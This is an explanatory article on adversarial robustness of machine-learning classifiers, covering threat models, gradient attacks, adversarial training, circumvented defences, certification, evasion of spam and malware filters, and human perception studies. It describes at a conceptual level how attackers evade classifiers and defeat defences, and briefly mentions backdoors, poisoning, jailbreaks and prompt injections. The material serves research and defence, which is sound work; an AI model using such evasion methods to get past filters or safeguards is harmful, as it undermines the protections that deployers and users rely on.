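# Why adversarial robustness matters for deployed AI models

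## What adversarial examples are and how robustness is measured

A machine-learning model is adversarially robust if it keeps giving correct outputs even when someone chooses its inputs to make it err. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, such as emails into spam or legitimate mail, or photographs into a thousand kinds of object. A classifier learns from labelled examples, and its developers usually judge it by how often it correctly labels new examples from the same source. This test does not account for people who benefit from a wrong label and can shape the input to get it. Researchers call an input shaped this way an adversarial example.

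People who want deployed models to withstand adversarial inputs give four main reasons: attackers try to evade classifiers; a machine should not fail where a person would succeed; failure in some uses, such as driving, is too dangerous to allow; and a public failure can damage the reputation of the organisation that deploys the model or lead to a lawsuit. Critics reply that the kind of robustness that researchers usually measure has little to do with what attackers do, and that its drawbacks often outweigh its benefits. Much of this disagreement is about what the term "adversarial example" covers and what the published percentages mean.

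### A broad definition and a narrow one

The broad definition comes from OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a post by Ian Goodfellow and five colleagues. It defines adversarial examples as inputs that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". The definition places no condition on how the input looks or where it came from, so it covers a spam email that gets through the filter or a rewritten piece of malware. By its wording, it also covers jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse) and prompt injections (instructions in content a language model reads, which it follows against its user's or operator's wishes).

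The narrow definition grew out of an experiment in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. They took images that a good neural network classified correctly and searched for tiny pixel changes that would make it err. They found such changes reliably, and on some datasets people could not see the difference between the altered images and the originals. Many later papers adopted the experiment's terms, so "adversarial example" came to mean an input that the model had handled correctly, altered by a small change, or perturbation.

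In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopt the broad definition and criticise earlier papers for mostly testing defences against examples that fit the narrow one. One of their examples is image spam, in which a spammer composes a picture from scratch to get an advertisement past a filter. The picture doesn't have to resemble any original photograph, so a filter that withstands every tiny change to a typical photograph may be no better at catching it. They sort attackers by the constraints those attackers work under, and argue that researchers usually justify robustness work by citing attackers in the broad sense but report progress using figures that cover only the narrow sense.

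Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that resistance to small perturbations does not imply resistance to realistic attackers. But they argue that a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. If they are right, the small-perturbation test can only show that a model is insecure. Goodfellow is an author of both papers, so the two positions are closer than the tone of the dispute sometimes suggests.

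### Evasion, poisoning and bad luck

Adversarial examples are used in evasion attacks, where the attacker controls only the inputs to a trained model. Chen and Liu (2022), in *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, separate evasion from attacks on the training phase. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model performs badly on new inputs. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a trigger in the training data, such as a small patch in the corner of some images, so that the model behaves normally until the trigger appears and then outputs a label the attacker chose. These attacks also need different remedies, since vetting the training data does not protect against evasion.

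Natural robustness is how well a model handles changes that nobody chose to make it fail, such as camera blur, fog or a hospital's new scanner. It concerns average performance under such changes, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst case. *RobustBench* (2020), the public leaderboard introduced by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, scores common image corruptions in a separate track. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails one time in a billion. A tester who tries a million random conditions has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail, whereas an adversary searches for the failure. Adversarial testing is therefore useful even where no attacker exists, because if a determined adversary cannot make the system misbehave, it is unlikely to misbehave by chance. This holds only for the changes the adversary was allowed to make, however, and fog alters an image far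 more than the perturbations in most experiments do.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

A threat model is a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. A claim of robustness has no definite meaning without one, because an attacker who is allowed to replace the whole image can always succeed.

The attacker's goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Researchers usually limit the attacker's capabilities by capping the size of the perturbation. If x is the original input and δ the perturbation, the attacker submits x + δ, and an ℓp norm measures the size of δ. For p of 1 or more, the norm is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute changes in each input value, each raised to the power p. Researchers mainly use four norms, which can rank the same two perturbations differently. The table below compares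 two changes to a grey image of 10,000 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Norm | What it measures | Four pixels, each changed by 0.5 | All 10,000 pixels, each changed by 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of values changed | 4 | 10,000 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the changes | 2 | 300 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line distance | 1 | 3 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.5 | 0.03 |

The faint change to every pixel is the smaller of the two under ℓ∞ but the larger under the other three norms, so a model robust in one norm can be weak in another. The most common benchmark uses ℓ∞ with a limit of 8/255. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit lets an attacker change every value by up to 8.

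An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the model's full design and parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Those outputs may include the model's confidence in each category or only the predicted label. Restricting attackers to black-box access gives limited protection because adversarial examples transfer between models. Szegedy and colleagues found that an image perturbed to fool one network often fooled others, including networks with a different architecture or different training data. An attacker can therefore query the target, train a substitute model on its answers, use full knowledge of the substitute to create adversarial examples, and submit them to the target. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how a defence works. They allow the defender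 to keep a small, easily replaced secret, just as cryptographers publish an algorithm and hide only the key.

### Attack and training as one optimisation problem

During training, a model's parameters θ change so as to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the model's output on input x is far from the correct label y. The attacker wants the opposite. With the model fixed, the attacker's problem is to find

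max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ε is the limit on the size of the perturbation.

A linear model shows why small changes to an image can have a large effect on a model's output. Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the products, and outputs "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.03. To lower the total, the attacker changes every pixel by 0.03, darkening those with a positive weight and brightening those with a negative one. Each change lowers the total by 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003, so together they lower it by 10,000 × 0.0003 = 3.

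If a coin flip decides the direction of each change instead, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by √10,000 × 0.0003 = 0.03, a hundred times less. The chosen perturbation moves an image's cat score from 1.5 to −1.5. Coin flips would have to land fifty standard deviations from their average to bring that score even to zero.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a linear explanation of adversarial examples. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, an attacker who changes each input by ε can move the score by εmn if every change pushes the score in the same direction. Changes with random signs move it by roughly εm√n, so the attacker's advantage over chance grows with the number of inputs. On a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the paper's attack raised the error rate from 1.6%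 to 99%.

For deep networks, the attack first computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction of change for each pixel that increases the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every pixel by ε in that direction, a procedure they named the fast gradient sign method. On handwritten digits, with a fairly large ε of 0.25, it made one kind of deep network misclassify 89.4% of the perturbed images. When they trained that kind of network on images with random noise of the same size, the error rate on adversarial images stayed at 86.2% or higher. Training on adversarial images reduced it to 17.9%. Random noise helps much less because it almost never points in the harmful direction.

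Linearity is a less certain explanation for the weakness of deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption and found that a deep network behaves less linearly along the attack direction than along a random one. The worked example is therefore best taken as an illustration of the combined effect of many small changes, which is exact for linear models but only suggestive for deep ones.

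Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single formula:

min over θ of the average, over inputs x with labels y, of ( max L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ).

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is adversarial training. For each batch of training images, the developer attacks the current model, then updates its parameters to improve its performance on the perturbed images. For the inner step, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps and brings the image back inside the allowed limit after each one.

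If the attack in the scheme's inner step misses the worst perturbation, the developer trains the network against weaker ones. Gradient steps are not guaranteed to find the maximum loss, so Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of images. The losses it reached clustered tightly, without outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that rare, worse perturbations might exist. The conjecture has held up well. They reported that their network still labelled 46% of images correctly under their strongest attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The RobustBench entry for their method, since tested with stronger attacks, shows 44.04%.

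### What robust accuracy measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack has perturbed each one within the threat model. In April 2026, the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 (ℓ∞, limit 8/255) listed an ordinary model with 94.78% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. The best defended model had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Both accuracies were lower on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred categories, where the leading model reached 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust.

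A robust model's clean accuracy is hard to judge without a baseline. Bunzel (2026) objects in *VanillaBench* that papers on robust models seldom report how well an undefended model does on the same task. Across four benchmarks, robust models score on average between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points lower than undefended models with the same or a similar architecture.

Robust accuracy is an average over test images, each under the worst perturbation the attack can find, so it is not a worst-case guarantee, as Gilmer and colleagues stress. A robust accuracy of 73.71% means that about 26 of every 100 images can be misclassified within the perturbation limit, including a few that the model already gets wrong unperturbed. An attacker who must use one particular image may fail, but one who can start from any of five randomly drawn images will find at least one that works about 78% of the time.

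The average may also be too high, because finding the worst perturbation is intractable in general and evaluators use the worst one they can find. Any robust accuracy measured only with attacks is therefore an upper limit, which a better attack may lower.

### Broken defences

The field has advanced largely through better attacks that find adversarial examples earlier attacks missed. A defence can make attacks fail by removing adversarial examples or by making them harder to find. OpenAI's post illustrates the second with a thought experiment in which a classifier that outputs probabilities is changed to output only the winning label. Tiny changes to the input then usually leave the output unchanged, so an attacker gets no gradient to follow. But the classifier still mislabels every image it mislabelled before, and an attacker can find those images by attacking a substitute model and transferring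 the results.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found this pattern across a whole conference. They examined nine defences that the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had accepted, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. Athalye and colleagues designed an attack for each situation:

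- Some defences cleaned the image with a step that had no usable gradient. Since the cleaned image closely resembled the original, the attackers ran the step as normal and then computed the gradient as if it had changed nothing.
- Where a defence transformed the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.
- Where a defence ran a long chain of computations that made gradients explode or vanish, they rewrote the problem in other variables so as to avoid the chain.

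Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked seven defences that relied on faulty gradients. They circumvented six completely and one partially, within the threat model that each defence's paper had set. Without the adversarial training that some of the papers added, four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy under attack, two fell to 5% and 9%, and the partially circumvented one fell to 55%. The two defences they examined that did not rely on faulty gradients were both forms of adversarial training. One of these, the method of Mądry and colleagues, scored 47%. By Gilmer and colleagues' count, their paper and two related ones showed that 18 defences were weaker than their inventors had reported.

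The seven papers had mostly run real attacks and reported the results accurately. Those results measured how well existing attacks worked against a new defence, but the inventors took them as a measure of how many adversarial examples remained. Carlini and colleagues therefore insist that an evaluation be adaptive, meaning that the evaluator studies the defence and builds an attack to defeat it. A defender has to rule out every method of attack, because an attacker needs only one that works. An evaluation is flawed if a one-step attack beats an iterative one, or if an attack with no size limit falls short of complete success, because the attack is then failing for reasons that have nothing to do with robustness.

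RobustBench tries to make such mistakes rarer by running AutoAttack, a fixed suite of white-box and black-box attacks, on every model, and by accepting outside evaluations that lower a score. AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. One 2024 defence scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first on the CIFAR-10 table, but an attack that used Athalye and colleagues' trick for missing gradients reduced its score to 73.10%. An older defence's score fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

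Some researchers think AutoAttack, the standard attack, is too strong to be informative. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, uses milder attacks because AutoAttack pushes nearly all undefended models below 10% accuracy. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack would rarely succeed in practice, because at a limit of 8/255 it alters images so heavily that even simple detectors catch almost every one. This argument is reasonable for an attacker who uses AutoAttack unmodified. It is weaker for an attacker who knows about the detector, because many earlier detectors failed once the attack took them into account, as Gilmer and colleagues note.

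### Certified robustness

Mathematical proof can avoid the contest between attacks and defences. A model has certified robustness on a given input if a proof shows that no perturbation within a stated limit changes its output. The proof is short for the linear model above. No permitted perturbation moves the score by more than 3, so any image that scores above 3 or below −3 is safe. For deep networks, the largest possible change in score is far harder to compute exactly, so certification methods generally rely on cautious estimates, which may leave some safe inputs uncertified.

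Attacks give an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and proofs give a lower bound. One certified model on the CIFAR-10 table has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and scores 32.64% against AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures, and no stronger attack can push it below 32.24%. Athalye and colleagues left two defences with provable claims out of their study of ICLR papers. But the certificate holds only for the norm and perturbation limit it specifies, and real attackers may not respect either. The guarantee also comes with low accuracy on unaltered images. The model's clean accuracy is 44.73%, so it mislabels more than half of them.

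## The case from attackers who choose their inputs

A deployer who trades accuracy on ordinary inputs for robustness needs a reason to expect unusual inputs. The oldest reason, which comes from computer security, is that some people lose out when a model works as intended, so they look for inputs that make it fail.

Carlini and colleagues give defending against attackers as one of three reasons to evaluate robustness. The other two, which need no attacker, are to find rare failures that random tests would miss and to measure how far machines still fall short of people, since perturbations can reduce a model that beats humans on ordinary inputs to random guessing. Because the reason affects the test, an evaluator protecting a spam filter from spammers who cannot see its parameters will design a very different test from one studying the worst case for a self-driving car's vision. Carlini and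 colleagues also doubt that the security reason applies strongly to altered road signs, a common example in the literature, because attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

### Gatekeepers and the people they block

The security argument concerns models that act as gatekeepers. Spam filters control which messages reach an inbox, and malware detectors control which files may run. Other models stop suspicious payments, take down posts that break a platform's rules, or match a face to a passport. The people these models block gain from getting past them, often financially.

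Average accuracy is a poor guide to how a model that screens inputs will perform against attackers, because it predicts later performance only if the inputs don't depend on the model. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) observed in *Adversarial Classification* that essentially all data-mining algorithms of the time assumed this, although spammers and fraudsters were already violating the assumption. Retraining on fresh data is only a partial remedy. Researchers had methods for concept drift, where the data change over time, as when new slang enters email. But those methods did not allow for changes that depend on the classifier itself, such as a spammer misspelling "free" because the filter penalises the correct spelling.

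The attacker also has the advantage of moving second. The defender must deploy a model before anyone can attack it, and the attacker can then study a fixed target until the next update. In *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton describe the resulting cycle, in which the adversary adapts to the current classifier, the defender updates it, and classifiers that did well at first degrade.

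Finally, an attacker can reuse a successful attack. Copies of a model share the same parameters, so an input that gets past one copy gets past them all. Attackers can sometimes reuse the perturbation too. Chen and Liu describe universal perturbations, which are single changes that make a model err on many different inputs or make several models err at once.

A worked example shows how much reuse matters. Suppose a filter receives a million malicious messages and misses 1% of them, so that 10,000 get through. Now suppose that one spammer finds a template that always evades the filter, and that messages based on it make up 20% of the million. All 200,000 of these get through, as do 1% of the other 800,000, which is 8,000. The total is 208,000, or 20.8%. If a share s of the malicious traffic uses the template and the filter misses a share m of the rest, the overall miss rate is

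s + (1 − s)m.

Halving m to 0.5% would stop only 4,000 of the 208,000 messages. The developer's test would not reveal the problem, because the template did not exist when the developer collected the test messages. The security argument is therefore that the developer should search for such inputs before deployment and judge the model by how it handles them.

### From spam filters to deep networks

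Researchers had worked out most of this argument before deep learning became popular. In *Wild Patterns*, a survey of adversarial machine learning, Biggio and Roli (2017) complain that many papers date the field to 2014, when work by Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to the vulnerability of deep networks. They date it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues published a paper on spam, and mention an even earlier demonstration that fake fingerprints made of plastic-like material could fool fingerprint readers.

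Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Their classifier was naive Bayes, then the usual choice for spam. It gives each word a score,

ln( P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ),

and blocks a message if the scores add up to more than a threshold. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. If the spammer can only add words, and each costs the same, the solution is simple: add the words with the most negative scores first. A rare word that is ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam lowers the total by about 2.3, so two of them will rescue a message that is 4 points over.

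One experiment tested a naive Bayes spam filter on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered. It missed all 481 after a simulated spammer added up to 20 words to each, and 408 when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms.

Dalvi and colleagues then built a classifier that accounts for the spammer's changes. When a message looks legitimate, the classifier also estimates how likely it is that a spammer made it by disguising an obvious spam message. It missed 93 of the 481 messages with added words, about as many as naive Bayes had missed when the spam wasn't disguised, and blocked no legitimate mail. It missed 164 of the messages with synonyms.

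These results overstate the strength of the defence, because the new classifier was given the spammer's costs and strategy, while the spammer still assumed an ordinary filter. Dalvi and colleagues also had the two sides take turns adapting to each other. The new classifier beat naive Bayes in every round, but with the heaviest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the game never reached a stable state. Words that the spammer added in one round became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and the classifier soon treated them as innocent again.

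In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) objected that a real spammer rarely knows the filter's parameters, and asked how much a spammer could learn by sending test messages to an account behind the filter. Their attacker starts with a spam message that the filter blocks and a legitimate message that it lets through. The attacker treats the legitimate message as a heavily altered version of the spam, undoes alterations one at a time or replaces two alterations with one, and keeps each change if the message still gets past the filter. For filters that add up word scores, Lowd and Meek proved that the final message has at most twice as many alterations as the minimum needed to get through.

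Lowd and Meek tried a faster version of the procedure on two filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median attack altered between 10 and 34 words and took between 9,000 and 261,000 test messages, depending on the filter and on the list of words the attacker could change. Attackers who used a list of 1,000 words instead of 23,000 needed less than a tenth as many test messages but altered a few more words. These medians exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a starting point, 16.3% for one filter and 27.6% for the other. On the other hand, both filters were set strictly enough to block 10% of legitimate mail, and a more lenient filter should be easier to evade.

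Reuse makes attacks worthwhile that would otherwise take too much testing. Nine thousand test messages would be far too many to deliver one advertisement, but the template in the worked example goes out 200,000 times, which is one test for every 22 deliveries.

Both spam papers dealt with simple classifiers. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) extended the attack to neural networks and support vector machines, a family of classifiers that can draw curved boundaries between categories. Its main application was malware in PDF files. The attack starts from a malicious file and uses gradient steps to lower the classifier's maliciousness score, while staying within a set distance of the original. The attacker aims for a file that the classifier confidently labels harmless, because the defender could catch one that barely passes with a slight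 change to the threshold.

This method can produce files unlike anything in the training data, where the classifier's score is unreliable and the search may stall before the file passes as legitimate. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a "mimicry" term that pulls the file towards known legitimate examples. They also tested an attacker with limited knowledge, who trains a substitute classifier on similar data. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the substitute's training set was 20% of the size of the original, and attackers with full or limited knowledge evaded support vector machines, sometimes with as few as five changes. Neural networks mostly withstood the attack without mimicry, but an attacker who used mimicry and had full knowledge of the network usually succeeded.

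Biggio and colleagues concluded that developers of security systems should look for attacks themselves and measure the damage before an adversary does. Chen and Liu extend this advice to a model's whole life. During training, attackers may poison the data or plant backdoors, and during deployment they can try to evade the frozen model. Each phase needs its own worst-case test, because ordinary accuracy can't reveal a backdoor or predict evasion. Chen and Liu also note that developers may compress a model after training it, and that updating a deployed model returns it to the training phase. A robustness test done before either change may not describe the model now in use.

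Chen and Liu are less convincing on how common attacks are. They cite a forecast, not a count, by the consultancy Gartner that 30% of cyberattacks by 2022 would involve poisoned data, stolen models or adversarial examples, a category much broader than evasion. They also cite a survey in which 25 of 28 organisations did not know how to secure their machine-learning systems, which is evidence of poor preparation but not of attacks.

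### How far the argument reaches

People who deploy a model as a gatekeeper have good reason to care about inputs chosen by an attacker, though how much reason depends on the application. Spammers can easily test messages on their own accounts, then send a successful one to everybody. Specially printed glasses, one of the physical attacks that Chen and Liu list, can fool a face-recognition system, but the same pair may not work on another face. A credit-card fraudster can avoid detection by forgoing certain purchases, but Lowd and Meek point out that this also reduces the fraudster's reward. They leave open what attackers can learn when test queries are prohibitively expensive. Finding out whether attackers take this much trouble in practice requires evidence from live systems such as Gmail.

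The argument also does not establish that small perturbations are the right ones to test. The early papers limited the size of the attacker's changes, but those limits represented the attacker's losses, because every altered word makes a sales pitch a little worse. Dalvi and colleagues counted added words, which amounts to an ℓ0 limit, and Lowd and Meek's general cost function is a weighted ℓ1 norm. Biggio and colleagues also say that the distance measure should reflect the attacker's effort or costs. The usual limit of 8/255 for images is not based on either. Carlini and colleagues say that the size of a change to malware may not matter at all, provided that the program still does its harm and the detector misses it. A developer of malware detectors who accepts the whole security argument might therefore test a detector against programs padded with useless code, without ever computing an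 ℓ∞ norm.

The argument also does not show that the model is the best place to defend. A template sent 200,000 times does great damage, but it is also easy to recognise. If the defender in the worked example notices the template after 10,000 copies and blocks the rest by an exact match, the total that gets through falls from 208,000 to 18,000, or 1.8%, with no change to the model. Biggio and Roli report that after image spam appeared in 2005, defenders similarly computed a short digital fingerprint, or hash, of each known spam image and blocked any image that matched.

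Spammers responded by adding random noise to the images, which gave every copy a different hash. Defenders then trained classifiers on the images' visual features, so the model again had to recognise new variants. How much robustness the model needs therefore depends partly on how easily an attacker can vary a successful input, and partly on how soon the defender's next update makes that input useless. Lowd and Meek ended their paper by asking whether knowing how to defeat a filter today would help against a retrained filter tomorrow. In Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game, the words that worked in one round failed in the next but worked again later.

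## The case from agreement between people and machines

Some researchers would want robust models even if nobody ever attacked one. If someone changes every colour value in a photograph of a cat by up to 8 steps out of 255, a person will usually still see the cat. If a model then answers "truck", its answer depends on something that means nothing to the person. Even if the model has labelled thousands of other photographs correctly, it may have done so partly for reasons that no person would accept, so on this argument its accuracy is a weak reason to trust it.

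Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, call the missing quality conceptual soundness, a model's tendency to use high-level features that people recognise as appropriate. They describe an imaginary classifier that labels a cat as a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. Tennis balls may often appear with dogs in the training photographs, but people don't use them to tell dogs from cats. Mangal and colleagues see every adversarial perturbation as a similar failure, because a meaningless change to the input changes the model's answer.

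The argument combines three claims, that the model is wrong about the perturbed image, that it uses different patterns from people, and that its users cannot predict when it will fail. One of these can be true without the others. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that an adversarial example has to cause a mistake, which is different from a disagreement with people. Whether a number is prime, for example, does not depend on what anyone thinks. A program that finds primes by a method no person could follow is unlike people, but it isn't wrong, and a user who knows that it always works can predict its behaviour perfectly. The correct label for a photograph does depend on human judgement, so researchers usually take the label of the original image as the truth and assume that the perturbation has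 not changed it.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence that ordinary models are unlike people. Ordinary training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so the classifier can use any pattern that predicts the label, whether it is a cat's ears or something too faint for people to notice. An attacker can reverse a faint pattern with a small perturbation.

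Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y of +1 and −1. A feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, which means that the feature tends to point to the right class. It is robustly useful if the average of

min y·f(x + δ) over all permitted perturbations δ

is also positive, which means that it still tends to point the right way after an attacker has done the worst. A useful feature that fails this stricter test is non-robust.

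A classifier might tell dogs (+1) from cats (−1) by two measurements, each with a bell-shaped spread. The first averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign is right 84% of the time. The second averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05, so its sign is right 98% of the time. An attacker who can shift each measurement by 0.2 reduces the accuracy of the first to 79%, but reduces the accuracy of the second, which was the more accurate of the two, to 2%.

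Ilyas and colleagues tested this account on CIFAR-10 by building new training sets. To make a "robust" dataset, they paired each training photograph with another chosen at random. They used gradient descent to alter the random photograph until both images produced nearly the same activity in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They then gave the altered image the label of the training photograph it was paired with. Because the random photograph had no connection with that label, what remained of it could not help a network predict the label. Only the features that the robust network used should have stayed useful. For comparison, they built a "non-robust" dataset in the same way using an ordinary network.

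They then trained new networks on these datasets in the ordinary way and tested them on the original test images. The table gives the results, with the attacker's limit measured in the ℓ2 norm.

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
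| Robust dataset | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Non-robust dataset | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust dataset produced a partly robust network, so vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method. However, Ilyas and colleagues still needed an adversarially trained network to make the dataset, and the new network had less than a third of that network's robust accuracy at the larger limit.

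Another of their experiments used training images that look mislabelled. They added a small perturbation to each photograph that made an ordinary network assign it to a chosen target class, then recorded that target as the correct label. In one version they chose the targets at random. In the other they moved every class one place along the list, so that all the cats became "deer" and all the dogs became "frogs". A person who studied these pictures would learn nothing useful from the first version and the wrong names from the second. Yet on ordinary test photographs, where guessing would score 10%, networks trained with random targets scored 63.3% and those trained with shifted targets scored 43.7%.

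The shifted version is the stronger evidence. With random targets, a perturbation might add a little visible evidence of the target class, and Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh's finding that this could explain a small part of the accuracy. With shifted targets, every label was wrong for what the picture visibly showed, so a network that had learned from the visible content would have called every cat a deer and scored close to zero. When Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with perturbations made against a robust network, the scores fell to 25.2% and 5.8%.

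Shared faint patterns would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted dataset. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

These results support the claim that models are unlike people, but they weaken the suggestion that a model's accuracy is spurious. The faint patterns predict the labels of photographs that the network has never seen, so they carry real information. Adversarial training discourages their use, which may be one reason it lowers accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial vulnerability a human-centred phenomenon because the patterns are brittle only under a notion of similarity that people chose. But their test photographs came from the same source as their training photographs, so the experiments do not show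 whether the patterns would still work with a different camera. A deployer who expects such changes may have reason to prefer features that people can see.

Some adversarial examples do not fit this account. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not transfer, and that a new network learns nothing useful from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights. These blind spots are faults because they do not benefit the model.

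### What robust training makes readable

The two measurements of cats and dogs also show why a robust model may be easier to interpret. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives a weight of 1 to the large measurement and 40 to the small one. These weights are the gradient of the classifier's score, which developers often display as an image to show which parts of a picture affect the answer. Here the small measurement would dominate the image, although the average dog and the average cat differ ten times as much in the large one.

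Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for two classes with bell-shaped distributions, adversarial training acts as if every direction in the data were noisier than it is. This has the most effect in directions with little noise, so the classifier relies less on small, precise measurements. In the worst case over possible class averages, its gradient then lies closer to the line joining the two averages. They offer this as an explanation for Tsipras and colleagues' finding that the gradients of robust image models look more meaningful to people.

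The internal representations of robust models also seem closer to what people see. When Ilyas and colleagues built their datasets from random noise instead of random photographs, the images that matched the robust network's representation resembled the original photographs, while those that matched the ordinary network's did not. Mangal and colleagues cite further studies in which robustness to small perturbations improved transfer learning, where developers reuse what a model learned on one task for another.

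Ilyas and colleagues argue that developers therefore cannot add interpretability to a finished model and must instead change what the model learns. If an ordinary model relies on patterns that people cannot see, an accurate explanation of its answer will make little sense to them, and an explanation they can easily follow must leave those patterns out.

But features that people can see may still be the wrong ones for a network to use. The tennis ball in Mangal and colleagues' example is easy to see, and a small perturbation would not remove it. Adversarial training would therefore do little to stop a network from relying on it. Mangal and colleagues claim only that robustness is necessary for conceptual soundness, and their example shows why it is not sufficient.

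### How susceptible people are

The argument assumes that people are immune to the perturbations that fool models. Elsayed and colleagues tested this assumption. Nobody can compute a gradient through a human brain, so they relied on transfer, optimising each perturbation against ten networks at once. They added a layer to each network that blurs images roughly as the human eye does. The perturbations changed colour values by 32 steps out of 255, which is large for this field, but people with unlimited time could generally still name the object.

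Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". They made more errors on perturbed images than on unaltered ones. This could simply mean that the perturbed images were harder to make out, so Elsayed and colleagues added two controls:

- They turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which preserved its strength but broke its match with the picture. With cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people were less accurate when the perturbation was the right way up. So were 16 of 24 people with spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 with broccoli and cabbage.
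- They showed a picture of something else, such as an aeroplane, with a perturbation towards one of the two available answers. Both answers were wrong, but people chose the targeted one more often than chance in all three groups.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) opens with a brief-viewing experiment. Its participant numbers match those of Elsayed and colleagues in every group, so it probably reports the same data and should not count as a replication. The new evidence comes from three experiments with almost 400 people each, which used smaller perturbations and had no time limit. Participants looked at two versions of one photograph and chose the one that was more like, say, a cat.

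In the most informative of these experiments, participants compared two versions of a photograph, such as one of an omelette, with one version perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The photograph itself showed neither. Participants had to pick the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like version in others, so a general preference for one image could not explain the results. When the perturbations changed colour values by at most 2 steps out of 255, people chose the version perturbed towards the named category in 52% of trials, where chance is 50%. A neural network not used to make the perturbations chose it in 85.3%.

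People and networks therefore respond in the same direction, so the faint patterns are not quite meaningless to people, contrary to a premise of the argument for conceptual soundness. But networks respond much more strongly, and the practical difference is large. Even with changes of 16 steps, people made relatively few errors when they only had to name what a single image showed.

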